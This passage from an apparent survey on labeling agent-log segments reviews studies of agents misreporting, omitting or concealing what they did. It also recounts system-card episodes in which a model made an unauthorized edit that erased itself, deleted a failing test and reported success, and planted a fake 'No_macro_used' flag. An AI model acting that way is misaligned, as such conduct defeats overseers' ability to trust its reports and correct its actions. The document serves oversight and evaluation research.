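The percentages also depend on where the segment begins and ends. Boundaries drawn where the agent's intention changes leave step 7 inside the space-freeing segment, so the 28 audit logs share a label with 212 harmless files. If step 7 were its own segment, the audit logs would be 100% of the files deleted in it, and a label describing the deletion would have to describe them. A segmenter could do this by starting a new segment whenever the agent begins to change a different kind of data, but the reviewer would have more labels to read.

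### Going back to the steps

A pipeline can recover an omitted effect if it rereads the original steps when it writes the higher-level label. Rereading all of them would defeat the purpose of working in layers, so practical systems reread only some, and they can miss the effect again by leaving out the step that caused it.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested this on court documents and novels. In ordinary merging, a model summarizes sections and then summarizes the summaries. Their variants also supply passages from the original text. In a manual check of summaries of one novel, 59.1% of the claims were correct with ordinary merging and 72.7% when the model had both the lower summaries and selected passages. When passages replaced the summaries, only 48.8% were correct. Ou and Lapata suggest that the merged passages may have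 lacked coherence and confused the model. The check covered only one book, but it suggests that a segmenter should read both the lower labels and the raw steps.

In their design, each higher level takes passages only from those selected at the level below, so a passage left out at the start never returns. One variant uses the lower summary as a search query. On the disk-space run, a search for "cleaned up old files" would favor steps worded like the agent's own description.

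Another approach is to go back only when the summary seems inadequate. The memory system in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) answers a question from its summaries if they contain an explicit answer, and otherwise starts a slower search. Asking whether the agent had deleted any audit logs would probably trigger the search, but asking how the agent freed the space would return "by deleting old files", which looks like a complete answer.

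Linking each label to its steps makes it easier for the reviewer to check them. In *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026), a model copies a quotation from the source for every claim it extracts. Ordinary code then searches the document for the quotation, and the system discards the claim if the quotation isn't found. Every sentence of the final summary can therefore be traced to a specific passage, and people checked claims 3.4 times faster than without this design. Guan notes that the link guarantees only that the passage exists, not that it supports the sentence. The system also favors claims that recur in several documents, which would count against something the agent did only once, in step 7. A link from "Cleared 2.1 GB of cache files" to the commands that deleted the cache would confirm the label but would not direct the reviewer to the audit logs.

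## How agents' accounts depart from what they did

A segment label copied from an agent's account repeats that account's errors and omissions, so the harm from copying depends on how often agents describe their work inaccurately or incompletely. Several studies from 2026 compared agents' accounts with records of their work. They measured final reports, change descriptions and individual claims, not segment labels, so they provide only indirect evidence about the quality of inherited labels.

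### Mistaken, selective and concealing accounts

A mistaken account contains a false or unsupported claim, with no sign that the agent was trying to mislead anyone. A selective account is true but leaves out something the reader would want to know. In a concealing account, the agent chooses its words or takes further actions to hide something from the reader.

Suppose the agent in the disk-space run reports that everything it deleted was old cache data. The report is mistaken if the agent selected files by age and never checked what they were, and concealing if it knew it had deleted audit logs and wrote this so that the user wouldn't ask about them. "Freed 2.1 GB by deleting old files" would be selective or concealing, depending on why the agent left out the logs.

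Comparing an agent's account with the log can show that a claim is false or that the account omits an effect, but usually not why. Most studies therefore count falsehoods and omissions without judging motives. The reason still matters because it affects which remedies can work. Asking the agent to list its side effects may fix a selective account, but it won't fix a mistaken one, because the agent hasn't detected its error. An agent that is concealing something may lie in the list too.

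### False and unsupported claims

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked a sample of 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers against the conversation and tool records that preceded them. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. Yang and colleagues don't report the share of individual claims that were unfaithful, but the precision and recall of their automatic detector imply that it was about a fifth of the 2,356 claims they could settle.

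They also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Less often, it had misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong file or version, or given a faulty technical explanation. Users noticed all of these errors and agents conceded them, so the proportions may differ among errors that nobody caught.

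Most of these agents had done real work. One added calls to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist in time. But the routine it called discarded every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. Another pushed a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy", when the health check had tested the previous version. If a segmenter labeled this phase "Deployed the fix to production", the log would contain a real push and health check to support the label. To find the error, the segmenter would have to identify which version the check had tested.

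Even a model with the full log can miss unfaithful claims in an agent's account. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, to find such claims, and it caught 60%. A detector built on the same model caught 87% when it also had their list of typical errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had worse results with the older Claude Haiku 4.5. It judged 67% of 99 claims supported by the logs, while a person reading the same logs accepted only 36%.

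Admissions of failure seem much safer to copy than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests how well coding agents build and improve other agents, found that the record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent has little reason to invent a failure.

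*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes found, 22.58% involved inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work. That share grew over time even as episodes became rarer overall. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users described, and 10.3% of the failures involved agents claiming actions they had not performed. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. Both percentages are shares of failures that people noticed, so they don't measure how often agents misreport.

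These sources also overlap, since Yang et al., Tang et al. and Kraishan et al. all used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs in early 2026. Agreement among their findings is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from three separate samples. Newer agents may describe their actions more or less accurately than these did.

### What accounts leave out

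An agent can mislead a reader without writing anything false. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. Each set fit in the model's context window. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else in the set. By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

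The final response was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. In 52.8% the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

Models differed in how they misled. When Grok-4.6 left files unread, it didn't mention this in 66% of runs and made a false claim in 10%. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 59% of its incomplete runs, and in none did it simply omit the gap. A segmenter told to reject false claims would miss most of Grok's misleading reports, because they mislead by omission.

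An agent's report can also reflect its plan rather than what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the sequence of actions in the plan, the log and the report for 2,327 sessions. When agents kept to their plans, their reports resembled the logs. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). The comparison used only six types of action, and reports typically had four claims, so it doesn't show that agents reported particular steps they had skipped. Still, the result is a reason for a segmenter not to take a phase's name from the plan.

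Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, used tasks similar to the disk-space run. In one, the prompt told the agent that the database disk was 95% full and that it should reduce usage immediately. In another, the agent had to tidy up a production database by removing everything not on a list. The agents sometimes deleted a backup copy of the orders table during these tasks. They ran on small open models, so the rates of damage may not apply to stronger agents.

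In at least 20% of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of it. Usually the agent had run out of turns before it could report, which happened in 17% of the damaging trials. At least 4.2% of the reports that agents wrote missed or denied the change. Kaya and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because their automatic scorer accepted some misleading reports. When there is no final report, a segmenter that relies on narration has only the remarks the agent made along the way, and those may describe what the agent was about to do.

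### Two episodes with Claude Mythos Preview

Good evidence of concealment is much harder to find, because a log rarely shows why an agent worded something as it did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to a limited group of partners in April 2026, is unusual because it also covers what was happening inside the model.

In one episode, an early version working on a coding task needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found an unauthorized way to do so and designed the change to remove itself afterward. In a code comment, it explained that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic calls this explanation "technically a plausible justification", and programmers do remove temporary changes for that reason.

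Researchers then examined the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. They used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words. When the agent ran the commands that removed the change, the verbalizer described the activations as a "cleanup to avoid detection". They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into patterns that researchers can associate with concepts. Patterns associated with strategic manipulation and concealment were active at about the same time.

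A segmenter would very likely have labeled these steps "Cleanup". The comment and the commands both support that label, since the commands did remove something. Even a comparison of the files before and after the run might have shown nothing, because the change had removed itself. Only a label that mentioned the unauthorized edit would have given a reviewer a reason to look.

The other episode happened during training. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test that had been passing. Instead of repairing the fix, the model deleted the file containing that test. It argued that the ban on modifying test files didn't cover deleting one, and it called the file a "redundant old version". It then reported that all five target tests passed and didn't mention the deletion.

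Everything Anthropic describes in that report was true, so the account looks selective from the log alone. The verbalizer's output suggests something closer to concealment, because it included worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The segment's label would depend on which part of the narration the segmenter used. A label based on the final report might be "Fixed five failing tests". One based on the model's reasoning might be "Removed redundant old test file", which mentions the deletion but repeats the model's excuse for it.

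The evidence about motives has limits. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer's output can include invented details, and gives more weight to concepts that recur in it. In the test-deletion episode, the output referred to grading on about 10% of the tokens. The sparse autoencoder showed a pattern related to knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder hadn't learned one. They also didn't test whether the hidden reasoning about grading affected what the model did.

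Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, and did not see any in the final version. It notes that the rate could be higher in other kinds of use. Automated monitoring may also have missed some cover-ups.

In another example from the card, the model was told not to use macros (small programs that automate steps in an application) but used them anyway. At the top of its script, it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The variable did nothing, but like a misleading code comment, it would stay in the log given to a segmenter even after a developer had filtered out the model's thoughts and messages.

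### Descriptions of code changes

The card's episodes are extreme cases. For ordinary work, the largest samples come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Each has a description for reviewers, so when an agent writes both the change and the description, researchers can compare the two.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, did this for 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They scored the match between description and code as

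s = 0.3·s_s + 0.4·s_f + 0.3·s_t

Here s_s measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, s_f measures whether the kinds of file it mentions changed, and s_t measures whether its wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counted as high inconsistency. The researchers chose this threshold using 600 pull requests that two of them had labeled by hand.

Only 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, had high inconsistency. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin, another company's coding agent. Chores, the routine maintenance that probably includes most cleanup, had the highest rate of any task type at 4.0%, compared with 1.0% for work on tests.

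Gong and colleagues classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly inconsistent with the code. In 45.4%, the main problem was phantom changes, which the description claimed but the code didn't contain. In 22.0%, the description omitted significant changes, and in 18.8% it was a placeholder or incomplete. These problems correspond roughly to mistaken and selective accounts, although nobody checked the agents' motives.

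The true rate of inconsistency is probably above 1.7%. In the hand-labeled sample, 74.2% of the pull requests that the score flagged were inconsistent, but it flagged only 54.8% of the inconsistent ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true rate would be about 2.4%. They may not hold, because the sample was deliberately spread across the range of scores. The rate calculation also counted partly inconsistent descriptions as consistent. And the score doesn't measure wording, so a description that called a permanent deletion "tidying" could easily go unflagged.

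Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others, and those they accepted took 3.5 times as long to merge (55.8 hours on average instead of 16.0). The difference remained after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent, but this doesn't show that the descriptions caused the delay. Only 115 of the inconsistent pull requests were merged, and 77 of those came from OpenAI's Codex, so the 3.5 figure depends heavily on one agent.

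Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They measured how similar each description was in meaning to its code by using CodeBERT, a model that turns text and code into lists of numbers, and comparing the lists. The average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, where 1 is a perfect match. Average word overlap was low, at 0.12 for agents and 0.10 for people. By these measures, agents described their changes at least as well as people did.

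Both findings can be right, partly because Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests. In the other study, maintainers rejected more than 70% of pull requests with inconsistent descriptions, so a sample of merged pull requests would exclude most of them.

An average also reflects rare cases very little. If 1.7% of the descriptions had a similarity of only 0.75 and the rest had 0.94, the average would fall by about 0.003, too little to notice.

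The similarity score also measures whether two texts are about the same thing, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. For example, the description "Clean up audit logs" and code that deletes the logs are both about audit logs. One false sentence in a long description would also hardly change the score. Half of the agents' scores fell between 0.91 and 0.96, but Ogenrwot and Businge don't report CodeBERT's score for a description paired with an unrelated change, so it's hard to know how impressive 0.94 is.

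Neither study covers effects outside the code. If an agent deleted files on a server while preparing a pull request, the description could match the code and still omit the deletion, the most important thing the agent did.

### How often copying would be harmless

Copying the agent's account would probably be harmless for most segments of ordinary coding work, though no study gives a percentage for segment labels. Yang and colleagues found that roughly four in five of the claims they could settle were faithful. Many of the unfaithful claims were about whether the work had succeeded, which a label such as "Fix the login test" doesn't have to state. Accounts omit nearly everything, but most of what they omit is unimportant. Only 0.3% of actions in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied matched their patterns for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletion.

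This estimate doesn't apply to every kind of task. In Smyth and colleagues' file-review tasks, more than half of runs ended with a misleading report, so a label such as "Reviewed all files" would often be wrong.

The harm from a bad account also usually seems modest. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of the episodes in which developers objected took extra effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. When users challenged a false report, resolving it typically took three more user messages and under six minutes of recorded agent time, according to Yang and colleagues.

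However, a reviewer reads labels largely to find the few segments where something went badly wrong, so the relevant measure is how often accounts of seriously harmful sessions omit the harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, ran current agents on them and used code to check the final state for harm. The agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash (57%) and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna (37%).

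These rates are far higher than the 4.2% that Kaya and colleagues found, even allowing for their lenient scorer. A likely reason is that many of the agents in Kaya and colleagues' study gave an explicit command to delete a table and so could recognize that they had deleted it. In most of the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the agent did what the task asked but missed an ordinary hazard. In one, it ran a project's tests without detecting that they used the live database. Missing the hazard both causes the harm and keeps the agent from reporting it, because the agent doesn't recognize that it has erased live data.

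Overall accuracy can almost completely hide an agent's omissions of serious harm. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 segments contain serious harm, the agent's account omits it in five of them, and every other account is accurate. Inherited labels would be 99.5% accurate, but a reviewer who opened only the segments with worrying labels would miss half of the harmful segments.

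## Experiments on what a model judge is shown

The model judges in these experiments gave verdicts on whole runs and did not label segments. Researchers showed them different parts of a run's record, asked whether the agent had succeeded or caused harm, and compared the answers with those of human experts or with checks of the environment. The results can show whether reading the agent's narration changes a model's verdict, but not what the model would have called steps 5–8 of the disk-space run.

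If a judge looking specifically for harm misses the deletion of the audit logs, a segmenter that only has to name the segment will probably not single it out either. But a poor verdict doesn't always imply a poor label, because a judge can also notice an action and evaluate it badly. A judge might read that the agent deleted 28 audit-log files and wrongly decide that this was normal maintenance, while a label that simply reported the deletion would still give the reviewer what they needed.

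Most of the studies report precision and recall. For verdicts of success, precision is the share of runs the judge called successful that really were, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge called successful. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

### A filter that the agent never applied

AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories of agents working on websites. Experts recorded whether each agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself needlessly. Lù and colleagues then compared 12 model judges with the experts.

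One of their categories of judge error is misleading agent reasoning. In one example, the agent reasoned as if it had applied a filter that it never applied, and the judge accepted this. A segmenter that made the same mistake would produce a label such as "Filtered the results", which is inherited from the agent and false.

Withholding the agent's account and describing what changed on the page instead could keep a judge from inheriting the agent's framing, but it may also lower the judge's precision. Two of the judges were built on the open model Llama 3.3. One read the agent's reasoning and the final page, and reached 67.7% precision. The other read summaries of how the page had changed during the run, and reached 52.5%, so nearly half of the runs it called successful had failed.

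The missing filter suggests why change summaries might do badly. If the agent never applies a filter, the list of changes has no entry for it, and the judge has to notice the omission. The final page would show the unfiltered results. A model also writes the change summaries, and it can leave out or misdescribe a change just as a segmenter can.

However, the comparison doesn't show that reading the agent's reasoning helped. The more precise judge also saw the final page, which may have mattered more, while the other judge depended on an extra summarizing step. The two judges also used different prompts, and a change of wording can alter how readily a judge answers "success", which affects its precision.

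Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run a cleaner test in *SeekJudge*. In their system, a model compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes down what changed. Another model identifies the button or field that the action hit. The judge reads the resulting timeline, which doesn't include the agent's reasoning, and can send queries about individual screenshots.

Wan and colleagues switched off the questions about screenshots and tested the system on 278 tasks with and without the change summaries. F1 was 72.6 with the summaries and 67.1 without. With both the summaries and the questions, it was 74.9. So change summaries can help, and they seem to work better when the judge can go back to the original evidence.

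The same system shows how little the type of input settles by itself. On AgentRewardBench, it had 74.2% precision with a model trained for the job and 46.3% with an untrained model of similar size. That difference of 28 points is larger than the 15 points between the two Llama judges, although both versions worked from the same kind of timeline. (The untrained version had higher recall, so part of the difference comes from a greater readiness to accept runs.)

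Wan and colleagues also found that showing a judge more screenshots can make it less accurate. They used 123 cases that a single screenshot could settle, and always included that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same run, the F1 of a judge built on a small model fell from 68 to 61, and its precision fell from 56% to 45%. Adding images of random noise didn't cause a similar drop, so the length of the input wasn't the cause. A segmenter may similarly misjudge the one command that matters in a long stretch of ordinary steps, though nobody seems to have tested this.

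Newer judges are better at detecting success than side effects. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 trajectories from AgentRewardBench, giving them the goal, the steps, shortened versions of the agent's reasoning and the final page. The general-purpose language models had 77–89% precision and 35–65% recall on success. Their F1 scores were 84–90% for detecting agents that repeated themselves, but only 27–34% for detecting side effects.

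Only 19 of the trajectories had side effects, so these last figures are rough. They still matter more for the audit logs than the success scores do, because a judge can correctly report that the nightly job ran again and miss what else the agent changed.

### Ordinary and misleading reasoning

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the agent's reasoning by adding or removing it while keeping the judges' other inputs the same. For each of 931 runs by agents operating phones, the judges were given the task, the actions and three screenshots, with or without the reasoning.

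A judge built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 83.8% of the time with or without the reasoning. The reasoning raised the accuracy of a judge built on GPT-5-mini from 87.1% to 88.8%. When the judges also had lists of the items on the screen, the reasoning again made no difference to the Qwen judge's accuracy and raised the GPT-5-mini judge's accuracy from 86.7% to 89.9%.

On ordinary runs, the agent's narration did no measurable harm to verdicts and sometimes helped. This makes sense if most of the narration is accurate, because it can fill in some of the many details that three screenshots leave out. But the people who labeled the runs had also read the agent's reasoning, so where it misled both them and the judge, the benchmark would count the judge as correct. An average over 931 runs is also a poor measure of how the judge does on the few in which the agent's account hides something important.

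*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that misleading changes to an agent's reasoning alone could raise judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

A developer can't tell in advance which segments have misleading narration, so they have to choose between losing some useful context on most segments and risking a badly wrong label on a few. The risk of wrong labels seems worse in a summary meant to help someone find serious problems.

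### What the judge is told to check

Experiments that change a judge's input often change its instructions too. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) separates the two changes using a simulated customer-support desk. A script handles each request correctly, and a program then inserts one fault into a copy of the run, so Mohammadi knows exactly where each faulty run differs from the correct one.

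In one fault, the agent issues a refund without first checking whether the customer is eligible. If the amount happens to be right, the customer gets the same reply as in the clean run. Four of the six types of fault leave the reply unchanged.

A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply could not have detected these four types, because its input was identical for the faulty run and the clean one. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, because it flagged many runs in general, including 33 of the 100 clean ones.

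Mohammadi's measure corrects for this by subtracting the judge's verdict on the clean twin from its verdict on the faulty run:

Δ = average of [ŷ(τ) − ŷ(τ₀)]

Here τ is a faulty run, τ₀ is its clean twin, and ŷ is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it doesn't. For the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge had a Δ of exactly 0. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, Δ was 1 because it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

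The instructions account for part of that improvement. When the model read every step but had to judge only the reply, Δ was 0.69, and it missed faults that it caught when told to check each step. A segmenter told to state only a phase's purpose may miss the deletion of the audit logs for the same reason.

Checking the steps didn't lead the model to check the agent's words. In another type of fault, the program added one of four invented promises to the reply. The judge that checked each step flagged one of these promises every time it appeared, but it flagged the other three only once in 42 faulty runs. Its Δ for invented promises was 0.18, hardly better than the 0.16 for the judge that read only the request and reply.

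These results come from a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, in a very tidy environment. A current model would probably catch more of the promises. The method would still carry over quite easily to segment labels. A developer could add steps that delete audit logs to clean runs and count how often the label changes. A segmenter that labels both versions "Cleanup" would score 0, even if that label were defensible for each run on its own.

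### The trajectory, the state or both

The most direct comparison of evidence from the log and evidence from the environment is by Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*. They asked whether agents had caused harm and used three main kinds of judge:

- The trajectory judge read the task, the agent's tool calls and its final message, and answered in one go.
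- The state judge had read-only tools for inspecting what the agent had left behind. The software withheld the trajectory and the final message.
- The combined judge had the same tools and the trajectory as well.

Within each comparison, all three judges used the same model and the same definition of harm. A second combined judge had inspection tools taken from the benchmark's own checks.

The runs came from three environments. In the first, agents had access to a Linux file system, and the harms included stealing files, logging keystrokes and making destructive edits. In the second, agents used a web browser, and the harms included stealing payment-card details and damaging the user's profile. Setia and colleagues confirmed the harms in both environments with a separate check that none of the judges could see. The third was OS-Harm, a benchmark of 150 runs in which agents operated a desktop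 computer. People had already labeled these runs as safe or unsafe.

The trajectory judge and the state judge both gave verdicts on 127 runs with real harm:

| Environment | Caught by both | State judge only | Trajectory judge only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 44 |
| Browser | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| OS-Harm | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 61 |
| All | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 | 127 |

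Overall, the trajectory judge caught 60% of the harms and the state judge 78%. Counting a run as harmful if either judge flagged it would have caught 86%.

The gap between the judges is widest in the browser results. A shell command usually shows what it does, but a click on a page doesn't, so the trajectory judge had much less information. In one run, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The trajectory showed the agent saving a card, but only the state showed that the user's card was gone. A segmenter working from the same log could honestly have labeled the segment "Saved payment card".

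The trajectory judge did slightly better on OS-Harm, catching 41 harms to the state judge's 39. In most of the cases that only the trajectory judge caught, the harm was that the agent obeyed an instruction it should have refused, and the computer ended up almost unchanged. Inspecting the final state can't reveal an attempt that left no trace. OS-Harm's human labelers also worked from the trajectories, which probably favored the trajectory judge. In the other two environments, harm meant a confirmed effect, which favored the state judge.

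One harm that both the state judge and the trajectory judge missed resembles the disk-space run. The agent deleted documents, and the state judge had no snapshot from before the run, so it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. The trajectory judge was shown the deletion command but didn't flag it, although the combined judge did. For the audit logs, this means that a checker needs either the command or an earlier snapshot to compare with the server's state afterward.

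The state judge's advantage may come partly from extra effort, since it could investigate at length while the trajectory judge answered in a single call. "State" also means something weaker in OS-Harm than in the file-system runs, because the OS-Harm state judge inspected recorded screens and the original files, not the live computer.

The trajectory judge read the agent's commands as well as its narration, so the comparison isn't between narration alone and effects, and the judge's misses don't show that narration misled it. For segment labels, the results are better evidence about what a log can fail to show than about inherited framing.

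### False alarms, cost and a judge that stopped looking

The state judge's extra catches came with more false alarms. Among 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, it flagged 14 and the trajectory judge flagged 6. Counting a flag from either judge produced 15 false alarms. In the browser, neither judge raised a false alarm, but the state judge failed to reach a verdict on 26 of 75 runs, often because it got stuck repeating the same inspection.

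The state judge was also slower and more expensive than the combined judge. With a cheap DeepSeek model on OS-Harm, it took 148 seconds and cost 3.6 cents per run, against 94 seconds and 2.1 cents for the combined judge. With GPT-4.1, the costs were 51 and 27 cents. Setia and colleagues would run the state judge once over a set of tests, rather than as a live monitor, to find kinds of harm that simpler automatic checks miss. They would then write new checks for those harms.

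The combined judge was cheaper because, once it had an account of what had happened, it did much less checking of its own. On the same 150 OS-Harm runs, it made an average of 12.6 tool calls, compared with 24.1 for the state judge. Of these, 7.4 and 18.5 respectively gathered evidence. This difference is too large to be chance (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁶), and both judges had the same budget.

Setia and colleagues' detailed counts don't show that seeing the trajectory made the judge worse in general. On the 126 harms for which both judges gave a verdict, the combined judge caught 102 and the state judge 98. Setia and colleagues do write that the combined judge missed more harms than the state judge, and in one browser run it missed a harm that the state judge had found. The combined judge also skipped checks, but some of these may have been unnecessary because the trajectory already contained the answer.

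The better-supported finding is that separate judges caught more harms than a combined one on OS-Harm. At least one of the two separate judges, trajectory or state, caught 77% of the harms, compared with 69% for the combined judge. In the other two environments, the difference was only one or two runs.

A person can also use disagreements between separate judges to choose which runs to review. On OS-Harm, the trajectory and state judges disagreed on 24 of 147 runs. When they agreed, they were wrong 15% of the time. Accepting a verdict on every run, with disagreements counted as harmful, would have been wrong 20% of the time. Segments could be handled similarly by writing one label from the log and another from the observed changes, then sending the segment to a reviewer if the labels conflict. But the final state can't show which segment caused a change, so the method would require snapshots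 during the run.

Giving judges tools to look through the trajectory itself also has mixed effects. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long computer tasks and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on successful and failed runs. GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it received the evidence directly and 80.9% when it could explore the evidence with a coding tool, but not every model improved. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 judged a run successful even though the run didn't match its instruction and had caused a bad side effect. GPT-5.5 rejected the same run.

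### Requests for reports and claims of authorization

Setia and colleagues also tested whether an agent's account of a harmful action could keep a judge from noticing it. They used two file-system tasks. In one, the agent copied a log of user activity into a folder called "stolen_user_data". In the other, it copied the user's notes and a data file into a folder called "exfil", short for exfiltration. The harmful command and its result were the same every time.

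The experiment varied the prompt given to the agent. The simplest version contained only the command. Three others added a short introduction and asked the agent to finish with, respectively, a one-line confirmation, a summary and a statement that it had completed the operation as specified. The last version asked for the same statement, but its introduction described an isolated lab, a lead security engineer and an authorized procedure. It also told the agent to assume that every instruction complied with policy.

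Each version ran three times per task, so each judge had six chances to catch the harm:

| Prompt given to the agent | Trajectory judge | State judge | Combined judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command only | 4/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Short introduction, one-line confirmation | 3/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Short introduction, summary | 2/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Short introduction, compliance statement | 4/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
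| Authorization introduction, compliance statement | 1/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |

Asking the agent for more narration did not lower detection. With the same introduction, the trajectory judge caught 3 of 6 harms when the agent wrote a one-line confirmation and 4 of 6 when it wrote a compliance statement. The authorization introduction coincided with a drop in detection from 4 of 6 to 1 of 6 overall, and from 3 of 3 to 0 of 3 on the first task.

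None of these differences is statistically significant. The p-value for the drop from 4 to 1 is 0.24, and for the first task alone it is 0.10. The agent also sometimes added commands to check its own work, so the logs differed in more than the narration. The experiment suggests an effect worth testing on a larger scale, but it doesn't establish one.

The claim of authorization came from the task prompt, so the effect, if it is real, isn't caused by the agent's narration. A developer who removed all of the agent's thoughts and messages before labeling a run would leave the claim in place, since a segmenter normally needs the task to make sense of the steps. It's also debatable how wrong the judge was. If a security engineer really has approved a procedure in an isolated lab, copying a log there may be acceptable, and the judge couldn't verify the claim.

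The reports in this test were also truthful. Setia and colleagues wanted to test whether a judge would believe a report of a deletion that had never happened, but the agent refused to write one. The ladder of prompts therefore shows how a judge handles accurate, favorable accounts of a harmful action, but not false ones.

The trajectory judge's explanations point to a related problem. Across the file-system and browser runs, the judge missed 31 harms. A phrase such as "as instructed" or "as requested" appeared in its explanations for 52% of those misses, but in only one of the 35 explanations for harms it caught. A word such as "routine", "maintenance" or "housekeeping" appeared in 35% of the misses and in none of the explanations for caught harms. References to an authorized environment were about equally common in both groups.

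The researchers chose the keywords for this search after reading the misses, and nobody checked by hand whether the phrases had influenced the verdicts. A judge that has rated an action harmless will naturally describe it in harmless terms. But a segmenter's output is the description itself. It could plausibly label the deletion of audit logs "routine maintenance", and that label could come from the agent's words, the user's prompt or an assumed purpose.

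The state judge and both combined judges caught the harm every time, even when the combined judges had read the claim of authorization. Because every score was at the maximum, these two tasks can't show whether the claim weakened their judgment. A task with a subtler harm might, since a folder called "stolen_user_data" is a very clear warning. The trajectory judge also saw the folder's name, in the command. For these runs, a plain label such as "Copied access.log to /tmp/stolen_user_data" would have alerted a reviewer to harms that the trajectory judge dismissed.

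## Labels drawn from commands rather than explanations

A segmenter can write a label such as "Copied access.log to /tmp/stolen_user_data" from the command alone, and a developer could have it label a whole run this way. No published system seems to do exactly this, but most of the pieces exist. The procedure below combines them, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

### From a command to a label

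1. Remove the agent's narration from the segmenter's copy of the log. Besides thoughts and messages, this covers tool-call descriptions, code comments and any text that a script merely prints. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar filter for auto mode, a setting in which a classifier decides whether an agent's commands may run.
2. Parse each command into a verb, an object and a scope. If a command deletes every file over 90 days old in a log directory, the verb is "delete", the object is the log files and the scope is the age limit. The name of the program isn't enough to determine the verb. As *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* points out, "cat" normally displays a file, but with a redirection symbol it can overwrite one. That system also splits compound commands into their parts, which a labeler should do too.
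3. Follow scripts and wrappers to what they execute. Anthropic tells its classifier to do this. If the agent writes commands to a file and then runs the file, the classifier judges the contents. If a Python script assembles a shell command, it judges the assembled command.
4. Use exit codes and outputs to mark success or failure. An exit code is a number that a program returns when it finishes, usually 0 for success. A failed deletion becomes "Tried to delete".
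5. Write the label from the verbs and objects, and leave out the purpose.
6. Keep every irreversible effect in the label, however small its share of the segment. If the label is too long, shorten the reversible effects first.

Filtering by author is harder when one agent hands work to another. The first agent's instruction appears as the user's message in the second agent's log, and Anthropic notes that this makes every task look fully authorized. A filter that removed only text marked "agent" would leave that instruction in place.

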